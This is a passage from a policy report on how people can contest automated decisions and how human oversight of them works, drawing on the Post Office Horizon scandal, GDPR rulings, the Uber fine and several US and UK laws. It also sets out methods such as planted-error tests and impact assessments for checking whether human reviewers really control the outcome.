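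But the calculation assumes that both the record and the rule are correct. If a credit agency has confused her with someone else, the software will advise her to pay off a stranger's debt. If the formula gives debt too much weight, she will adapt to a bad rule and the next applicant will face the same one. The advice can also become outdated, because the lender may change its formula while she is saving.

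Recourse is a particularly poor substitute for an appeal when the person is already entitled to what she asked for. Maria might bring her score below 0.8 by replacing her short contracts with one long one. But the law entitles her to the benefit at her current income, so the office would be asking her to change how she works to make up for its mistake.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

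People who challenge a computer's output may also have to overcome a legal presumption in its favour. The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, around 2000. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to make good any shortfall the system reported, and many faced charges of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

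In England and Wales, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, with effect from 2000. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the repeal because the requirement was burdensome and didn't catch the errors that mattered. Courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

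The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the law presumed that the computer was working properly. Once the Post Office produced a Horizon record showing money missing, the court could treat the record as correct unless the subpostmaster pointed to a fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults, and helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble. Without that evidence, theft and carelessness seemed the only explanations left.

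Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, had the same difficulty in a civil case in 2007. He could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. The judge ordered him to pay the Post Office about £26,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

A system can be very reliable in general and still produce many false shortfalls. Suppose 12,000 branches each submit monthly accounts, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one of every thousand sets of accounts. That makes 144 false shortfalls a year, although the system is right 99.9% of the time. To decide whether a particular shortfall is real, a court needs to know how many genuine shortfalls there are and what the fault looks like, which it cannot learn from the system's general reliability.

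In 2019, after more than 550 claimants had sued the Post Office, a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

The 2024 statute did not change the presumption, which was still law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming it. The ministry wanted to separate evidence that software generates from more routine digital evidence, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. Marshall and colleagues had already suggested a two-stage approach in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). A party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors and how the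 organisation manages changes to it, and would have to prove more only if these disclosures raised doubts. This would take some time in every disputed case, but far less than the old requirement, and the party that has the records would do the work.

### Challenges under European Union law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows solely automated decisions with significant effects only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them. A claimant's rights against a benefits office may therefore depend mainly on national legislation.

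The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions from its scope. The Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, described earlier, by treating a credit score as a decision where lenders draw strongly on it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check suggested that she could not pay. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court tied this right to her ability to contest the decision. It held that the credit agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure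 and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The agency could not refuse to explain simply because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It had to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to recourse and has a similar weakness, because she could find out that an old address had lowered her score but might still not know why anyone's address should count.

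Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies when an organisation makes a decision based on output from a listed high-risk system, such as one used for recruitment, credit or public benefits. A person can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision, so she still needs another law that gives her an appeal. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but it may have little practical effect until December 2027, because the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems until then.

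Article 22 may also change. According to PPC Land's *dutch regulator fines uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could then decide by software alone even where a person could have made the decision. This would mostly affect the contract exception, since a company could no longer lose a case on that ground alone. The proposal was still pending in August 2026.

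### The Uber fine

The largest penalty yet under Article 22 is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud and drivers with low customer ratings, so they lost access to their work. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

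The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains the legal reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). No human took part in the decisions, and a driver whose account is blocked cannot earn money from rides. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that human review would have counted only if it could have changed the outcome.

Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of the period and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many people lost income. The fine reflects Uber's turnover,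 which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion in 2025. It is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the maximum is 4%.

Uber drivers contested their suspensions together. A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a complaint for 171 of them in 2020. A driver acting alone would have struggled to show that his suspension was part of a pattern, and he might not have known that software was responsible. The complaint led Uber to change the rule, since the Board reports that the company has stopped the violations. But the decision came six years after the complaint, and the fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers get their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

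### Rights in the United Kingdom and three American states

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 departs from the European rule by generally letting organisations make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a company can now rely on its "legitimate interests" to justify such a decision, which EU law does not allow. The law firm adds that Uber's process might still have been unlawful in Britain, because drivers would still have needed information and a way to get human review.

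American states have taken different approaches. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but, before that law took effect, replaced it with the narrower SB 26-189. Connecticut gave people a right to question certain results in a 2025 amendment to its privacy law, while its 2026 act mainly gives workers notice. California's privacy regulator has issued rules that let people opt out of some automated decisions.

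| Law | Who can use it | What they can do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | February 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | People who receive an adverse decision that software materially influenced, in areas such as work, housing and credit | Correct wrong data and request human review, as far as commercially reasonable | January 2027 |
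| Connecticut, 2025 privacy amendment | Consumers subject to an automated decision with significant effects | Question the result, learn the reason and review their data, where feasible; in housing cases, correct the data and get a new evaluation | July 2026 |
| Connecticut, 2026 act | Job applicants and employees | Receive notice that an employer uses automated technology in employment decisions; the act adds no general right of appeal | October 2027 |
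| California, privacy regulations | Consumers, job applicants and employees, when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Opt out, or appeal to a person if the business offers an appeal in place of the opt-out; obtain information about how the software was used | January 2027 |

California's opt-out lets someone avoid a system before it makes a mistake about her, which no appeal can do. But she will use it only if she reads the notice and expects a person to treat her better. Colorado's right to a review can apply even when a person made the final decision, so it is broader than California's opt-out in that respect, but the phrase "commercially reasonable" gives businesses room to refuse.

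None of these laws lets an individual demand that an organisation change its rule for everyone. The California and Connecticut privacy laws do not cover state agencies, so people who claim public benefits there have to rely on constitutional rights, such as those recognised in *Goldberg*, and on the appeals that each programme's legislation provides.

### How often people appeal, and what their appeals reveal

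In a survey by the Dutch authority, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. Published cases are rare. A 2022 review by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, found just over 70 court judgments and regulators' decisions on automated decision-making across Europe. That count excludes requests that companies settled privately, so it cannot show how often people ask for a review or how often they succeed.

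There are better figures for American health insurance, though they cover decisions by both people and software. Under the Medicare Advantage programme, private insurers cover older and disabled people. The research organisation KFF found that these insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

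The success rate of appeals may not hold for people who did not appeal, because the choice to appeal may depend on whether a person was wronged. At the benefits office, 760 people were refused, 60 appealed and 30 won. If the other 700 were wronged as often as the 60, 350 wrongful refusals still stand. But someone with payslips that prove her case has more reason to appeal than someone who knows she earns too much. On the other hand, illness or poor English may both cause a mistake in a claim and keep the claimant from challenging it.

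A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the share of appeals that succeed, and let *r* be how many times as likely a wronged person is to appeal as someone correctly refused. If the tribunal always decides correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong is

*q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

When *q* is one half, the share of refusals that were wrong is 1/(1 + *r*). If wronged people are as likely as others to appeal, *r* is 1, so 380 of the 760 refusals were wrong and 350 remain uncorrected after the 30 successful appeals. If they are three times as likely to appeal, 190 refusals were wrong and 160 remain uncorrected. If they are half as likely, about 507 were wrong and 477 remain uncorrected. In the office's best case, described at the start, every wronged person appealed and no wrong refusals remain.

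Under the formula, about 31% of the insurers' refusals would have been wrong even if patients with a good case were ten times as likely to appeal as the others. That estimate may be too high, because some patients win by sending documents the insurer did not have at first, and a refusal can be reasonable on incomplete evidence. Anyone defending the insurers would still have to explain why over 80% of appeals succeed.

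The office could replace these guesses with a measurement by extending the random checks described earlier to refusals that nobody challenged. This would also help people who would never have appealed.

### Building systems that people can challenge

Planning for challenges before buying a system costs less than waiting until people start losing appeals. Alfrink and colleagues call this contestability by design. From research published between 2016 and 2021, they identify five features of contestable systems: built-in limits on what the software can do by itself, ways for users to correct or override it, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system.

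They also list six practices for the organisation, including quality checks before and after launch, outside oversight, and what they call "agonistic" development, in which people who disagree about a system argue over its data and assumptions while designers can still change them. Before the benefits office refused anyone because of gaps in employment, a group representing people on short contracts could have objected to counting those gaps.

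One built-in safeguard would send each decision through a second system from outside the organisation and refer disagreements to a person. The second system would also keep a record that outsiders could inspect. It would help only if its mistakes differed from the first system's, and language models often make the same ones. Alfrink and colleagues present their framework as a starting point for testing, so it is not yet evidence that these features lead to more wrongful decisions being reversed.

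Landau and colleagues say designers should test the process with real cases before launch and involve the lawyers who handle appeals. If people could lose benefits because of a system, designers should choose a technique those people or their representatives can understand. They also say an agency should keep an "off-ramp", a way to stop using automation if the system proves too hard to contest.

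They also insist that an agency be able to reproduce any decision someone challenges. If Maria appeals in March and the supplier updated the software in January, the office needs the old version, its settings and the data it used. A language model makes this harder because it may produce a different draft from the same file each time. The office would need to save the original draft and the exact version of the model, and even then it could struggle to establish why the model wrote what it did.

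The office could also record why each successful appellant won. Suppose 18 of the 30 successful appeals involved gaps between short contracts. The office could search its files for the same pattern and find, say, 120 more people among the 700 who never appealed. It could then reopen their claims without waiting for them to ask, and stop the software from counting such gaps against anyone else. To do this, it needs authority to change the software and staff who can recognise a wrongful refusal.

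## Whether a human reviewer keeps control

At the benefits office, a caseworker is supposed to catch wrongful refusals before anyone needs to appeal. The software recommends 800 refusals a year, and none takes effect until she approves it. This is a form of human oversight, which means that a person can understand, override or stop an automated system. If she spends 40 minutes on each file, enough to read the documents and phone the claimant, the reviews take about 533 hours a year. At three minutes each, they take 40 hours. In both cases, the office can truthfully tell a court that a person approved every refusal.

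### What the law asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act splits the duty of oversight between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the builder must design the system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose supervisors who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

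In British law, the quality of the review determines which rules apply. A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone affected by a significant decision of this kind gets the safeguards described in the previous section. The ICO explains the phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance. A reviewer should assess the decision while she can still change it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the result. She has to do this for every person, because spot checks would leave some people with a decision that nobody had looked at. Helping to design the software doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

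The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to issue final guidance in the summer. A statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from its inquiry into recruitment, shows how strict this test could be. A hiring manager can see every applicant's answers and their red, amber or green score. She was trained to review all the scores, but she prioritises the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though she made each one, so whether a decision counts as human can vary between applicants reviewed by the same manager.

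This gives an organisation an incentive to believe that its reviewers are doing their job, because it then has no duty to offer the safeguards for automated decisions. If that belief is wrong, a claimant gets a three-minute review and nobody tells her that she could have asked for a proper one.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

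The law does not define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that its managers only consult the score, as SCHUFA argued that lenders made their own decisions. The word "corroborate" may also be a problem, because it encourages the reviewer to look for evidence that supports the software. A warehouse worker with a poor productivity score probably has something in her file that is consistent with it.

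The act is also narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators dropped a clause letting workers sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A large employer might find it cheaper to risk the penalty than to pay for careful reviews.

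### Five things a reviewer needs

These rules all imply that a reviewer controls a decision only if she has the information, competence, time, authority and incentive to overrule the system when it is wrong. The AI Act and the British draft cover information, competence and authority fairly thoroughly, but time and incentive much less. The AI Act refers only to "necessary support", and the British draft explains when a review must happen but not how long it should take.

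*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The system must give the reviewer a way to intervene, and she must have access to the relevant information, be able to override the system, and have "fitting intentions", meaning that she is really trying to protect the people affected. The EDPS adds that organisations must give reviewers enough time and must not make them fear the consequences of an override.

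Reviewers may lack control in practice even when they have the formal authority to change a decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

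More information does not always help reviewers. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A caseworker who reads "income inconsistent with declared hours" under a score may likewise feel that she has checked the claim when she has only checked that the sentence makes sense.

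The best recent evidence on incentives comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, where Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,400 professionals making recruitment and lending decisions. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and others saw none. Those who saw recommendations were no more likely to follow the fair ones than the unfair ones. Participants also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied. So training reviewers to recognise discrimination may achieve little if they think their employer doesn't want them to object.

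A daily target could have the same effect at the benefits office. A caseworker who must close 100 files in five hours has three minutes for each. Every call to a claimant puts her behind, and no one will thank her for preventing a refusal.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks policies that require human oversight do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 of them. His argument has three premises:

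1. People cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them.
2. The policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because the promise of a human check answers objections to the system itself.
3. When the system does harm, the blame moves to the reviewer and away from the agency that chose it and the company that built it.

Green concludes that oversight policies create a false sense of security and that a government should not treat the presence of a reviewer as a reason to adopt an algorithm.

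Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the first premise, such as the students who followed a cockpit aid's wrong instructions and the many judges who did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Bainbridge also saw a difficulty in supervision itself, because engineers install an automatic system to do the job better than the operator and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. But a caseworker can correct software that is better than she is across all 800 claims if she has relevant information that it lacks about one of them, for example that a claimant's employer has gone bankrupt and stopped issuing payslips. The premise is true of many reviewers in the conditions they usually work under, but not of reviewers in general.

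A Wisconsin case illustrates the second premise. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings were secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using COMPAS with written warnings about its limits, partly because the judge could disagree with the score and had other reasons for the sentence. The judge's freedom to disagree thus helped keep a disputed tool in use, though the court might have allowed it anyway. Developers may also test less carefully if they expect users to catch mistakes. The EDPS makes this criticism of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on doctors to notice, but many doctors lacked the time and the understanding of the system to challenge it.

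A useful term for the third premise is the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Elish writes that the moral version protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators criticised her but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. She only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, a person blamed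 for a failure they had little control over, because she could have watched the road. A caseworker whose manager allows her three minutes a file fits it better, because she has less choice but her name still goes on the refusal.

Albright's findings from Kentucky seem to point the other way, suggesting that a recommendation protects a judge from blame. Both effects may exist. In any single case, agreeing with the software is usually the safe choice, because few mistakes come to light and a caseworker can point to the score if one does. But if hundreds of mistakes emerge at once, the agency has a signed approval for each and could blame the caseworkers who signed them.

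Green would let agencies keep human reviewers, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. This would delay useful systems as well as bad ones, and some of the harm would fall on people waiting months for a benefits appeal. Still, his demand for evidence seems reasonable, since an office can test its reviewers in a few weeks.

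### Where reviewers do help

Supporters of human oversight can answer that much of Green's evidence comes from reviewers who were unlikely to do well. In their view, oversight works when reviewers have few cases, find out quickly whether they were right, and have information the system lacks.

The ICO's inquiry offers some support for the point about the number of cases. Hiring managers who barely looked at low-scoring applicants did weigh up the scores, profiles and answers of those who got through. But the number of cases may not be the reason, since managers had more to gain from reading the successful applications. They had to work with the people they hired and would never meet the people they rejected.

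The evidence on feedback is more encouraging. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned from feedback to distrust a bad chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's, feedback combined with a small reward led people to reject more wrong answers. But these experiments were short and used questions with definite answers, so they do not show that a caseworker would stay alert for years.

Good reviewers seem to differ from bad ones in using knowledge the system lacks. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study, 10% of the judges beat the bail algorithm when they overrode it. The study found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have, while the other judges seemed more likely to overreact to striking events. An override is therefore much more valuable when it rests on a fact about the case than when it rests on a feeling that the score looks too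 high.

None of these studies tests all three conditions together in a working office. The Joint Research Centre's experiments also suggest that these conditions are not enough. A well-informed reviewer with plenty of time may still side with her employer, so the organisation also has to want its mistakes found.

The benefits office could meet the conditions with a moderate amount of extra staff time. Careful reviews would take 493 hours a year more than hurried ones, or about 30% of a full-time post. Most of the value would probably come from phoning the claimant, since a caseworker who only rereads the fields the software has already used has little basis for correcting the software. For feedback, the office could tell each caseworker how appeals against her decisions turned out.

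### How to tell which review took place

Organisations' own reports that they check the software's output are not very informative. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of British organisations that had adopted AI reported checking its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. But many employers in the recruitment inquiry believed people were in control when they probably were not.

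The overturn rate looks more objective, but it combines three unknown quantities. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reverse, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they reverse by mistake. The overturn rate is then

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office's good scenario spend 40 minutes on each review and catch 40 of 70 errors. Then *e* is 8.75%, *d* is 57% and *f* is zero. If caseworkers in the bad scenario spend three minutes on each review and catch 40 of 420 errors, *e* is 52.5%, *d* is 9.5% and *f* is still zero. The overturn rate is 5% in both scenarios. It would also be about 5% if a caseworker reversed every twentieth recommendation without opening the file, however good or bad the software was.

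For the same reason, a regulator should not set a target for overturns. Careful caseworkers who caught 57% of the errors in the bad scenario would overturn 240 recommendations, or 30%, while equally careful ones with good software would overturn 5%. An office that had to reach 10% could do it by reversing refusals at random. A low rate is still a reason to investigate. In 2019 the ICO took the view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show they have genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019).

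The office can measure *d* directly by planting errors. It takes 40 old claims from people who proved to be eligible, attaches a false recommendation to refuse to each, and mixes them in with the new files. Caseworkers as careful as those in the good scenario should catch about 23 of the 40, and those in the bad scenario about four. The office can then estimate the number of real errors by dividing the 40 real reversals by the share of planted errors caught. This gives about 70 errors in the good scenario and about 400 in the bad one. At 40 minutes a file, the test takes 27 hours of caseworkers' time.

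The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, hurried reviewers will look careful. Errors from old claims that succeeded on appeal are harder, because caseworkers missed them the first time, so they make reviewers look less careful than they are. The office should therefore include both errors that caseworkers once caught and errors they missed. It also has to remove the planted files before the system sends anyone a letter. The EDPS recommends the method partly because it keeps people alert, and immediate feedback also helps reviewers learn from each test.

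Blind re-decisions show how much the recommendation influences caseworkers. A second caseworker decides a claim independently, without seeing the score or the first caseworker's decision. The EDPS calls this a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". Suppose the office does this for 60 of the 800 flagged claims, mixed with ordinary ones so that the second caseworkers can't tell which were flagged. If they usually judge correctly, they will refuse about 91% of the flagged claims in the good scenario and about 48% in the bad one, while the caseworkers who saw the score refused 95% in both.

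The 60 re-decisions take 40 hours, as long as hurried caseworkers spend on all 800 files. Caseworkers also disagree with one another even without software, so the office should have two people decide some of the claims blind. If they differ on one claim in ten, the four-percentage-point gap between 91% and 95% means little. The 47-point gap in the bad scenario would be hard to explain unless caseworkers were deferring to the software.

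A third test is to compare reviewers, which takes little work if the office assigns files at random. Four caseworkers with 200 files each should reverse about 10 recommendations apiece, and if they all review in the same way, chance will seldom take anyone below 4 or above 16. Suppose they reverse 28, 7, 4 and 1. A claimant's result then depends on who reviews her file. The caseworker with 28 reversals may be the only one reading the documents or may be too generous, and the office could use the planted errors to find out which. The office would learn less from similar counts, because all four caseworkers may be skimming.

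The office's computer logs can show that a file was not open long enough for a full review, but they can't show that a caseworker spent the whole time reviewing a file that was open for longer. If the tests show that caseworkers catch only a tenth of the errors, the office has to give them more time or stop counting their approval as a safeguard. Under the ICO's draft, a British office in that position would probably be making solely automated decisions, and would have to tell claimants this and let them ask for a person to decide.

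## Measures that keep a procedure replaceable

Careful reviewers can catch more of the software's errors, but they don't make the software easier to give up. The benefits office would still need 9 million to replace its risk score and would still depend on the supplier to explain the threshold. Other measures aim to keep the procedure itself replaceable. They apply before an organisation buys a system, while the system runs, when it comes up for renewal, or when the organisation wants to go back to deciding without it. Governments have adopted several of these measures, though compliance is often poor, and a few are still mainly proposals.

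### Impact assessment before adoption

An organisation is freest to choose before anyone depends on the system. In an impact assessment, it answers questions at this stage about what the system will do and whom it could harm. Officials then have to justify the system before staff and records have adapted to it.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal institutions to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before using an automated decision system. They must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The directive covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so an institution can't avoid the requirement by having a caseworker sign each refusal.

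The accompanying questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. If the safeguard answers score at least 80% of the available points (60), the institution reduces its risk score by 15%. The final score places the system at one of four impact levels.

Suppose the benefits office scores 90 for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and makes the system Level III, or "high impact". In the directive's 2023 version, a person must make the final decision at that level, and the head of the department must approve the system. If the office earns 60 points for safeguards, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where neither rule applies. With 59 points it would stay at Level III. A single answer can therefore determine whether these rules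 apply, and the people answering may well want the project to go ahead.

Institutions using the tool are also supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On a risk question, this lowers the risk score, so an office that doesn't know whether its supplier's algorithm keeps learning could be rated less risky than one that knows it does.

The tool covers how reversible a decision is for the person affected, but its list of risk areas does not include how hard it would be for the institution to stop using the system, which is the bigger gap for lock-in. The benefits office could add this question itself and estimate the cost of leaving after one, five and ten years.

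Most of the expense is staff time, since the guidance recommends a team from several disciplines and has it complete the questionnaire twice. Compliance seems to have been poor. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments, years after the directive took effect in 2019. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal and that some are. The number may have risen since, because existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to meet the directive's requirements, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework.

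### Contract terms that make leaving cheaper

The contract is the next opportunity to keep a procedure replaceable, and the buyer's bargaining position is usually strongest before signing. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) tells federal agencies to include terms that keep a change of supplier from becoming too expensive. These terms can require the supplier to pass on its knowledge, let the agency move its data and models elsewhere, give the agency rights to code produced under the contract, and state prices clearly. The memo has applied to new calls for bids and renewals of older contracts since the end of September 2025.

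Canada's directive also requires a department that uses proprietary software to keep every released version, which helps when reviewing old decisions. The department must retain the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it.

These terms directly reduce switching costs. If better terms had cut the benefits office's costs for converting records and leaving its contract early from 3 million to 1 million, the whole change would have cost 7 million instead of 9 million. That is less than the 8 million the change would have saved over the four-year budget, so the finance department would have had no reason to reject it.

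A supplier may charge extra for contract terms that make it easier for a customer to leave. If the terms add 50,000 a year to the price, the office pays 500,000 for them over ten years. Suppose they would save it 2 million if it left. Counting only that saving, the terms are worth buying if the chance of leaving is above one in four.

A contractual right to export data cannot bring back caseworkers' notes that the office threw away. The exported files may also be useless to anyone else, which the office could check by loading a sample into another program every year. There is little evidence on how many contracts contain such terms. The American memo leaves agencies to decide which protections to use.

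### Public inventories and Australia's new duty

When The Conversation counted 18 Canadian assessments, Canada had no public list of federal systems, so outsiders could not tell whether 18 was most of the required number or a small fraction of it. The government published a list in November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). An inventory addresses a simple cause of lock-in: nobody can question or plan to replace software they don't know about. Compiling one takes relatively little work, because each agency only has to list what it already runs.

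A list may still omit information that outsiders need. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian register, cites research showing that an algorithm's outputs are often not enough to hold anyone accountable. The system's behaviour also depends on workflows and data that agencies may never document.

From 10 December 2026, Australia will require most businesses with a turnover above 3 million Australian dollars, as well as government agencies, to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision with significant effects on someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains that the policy must describe the kinds of information used and which kinds of decisions software makes alone or helps people make.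 Breaches can lead to civil penalties.

The duty covers much more than AI, and even a spreadsheet formula can count. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) gives an example from the regulator's guidance, in which a business lets employees draft performance assessments with an AI chat tool and uses those assessments to decide promotions. A business also remains responsible when an outside company runs the software.

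Australian freedom of information law already required agencies to publish details of their decision-making, but practice can lag far behind such a duty. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it. Some of the other 19 may not have used their authority, so the review doesn't establish that all of them were hiding automated decisions.

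Organisations may learn much more from the new duty than the public does. To write its disclosure, a company has to find out where software shapes its decisions, and it may have to demand that information from suppliers. Under such a rule, the department behind Robodebt would have had to tell the public that a program used income data to raise debts, but perhaps not that the program averaged a year's income.

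### Independent audits

Suppliers and managers hold most of the evidence about how well a system works, and both may prefer to keep the system. An audit gives someone else access to that evidence. Memo 25-22 requires agencies to run independent evaluations on their own data. The supplier should not be able to see this data beforehand, because it could then prepare for the test.

"Independent" has a weaker meaning in the companion memo on how agencies use AI, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), where the independent reviewer of an impact assessment is someone in the same agency who did not help develop the system. Canada goes further. According to its government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at Levels II to IV must undergo peer review, and the department must publish the review or a summary.

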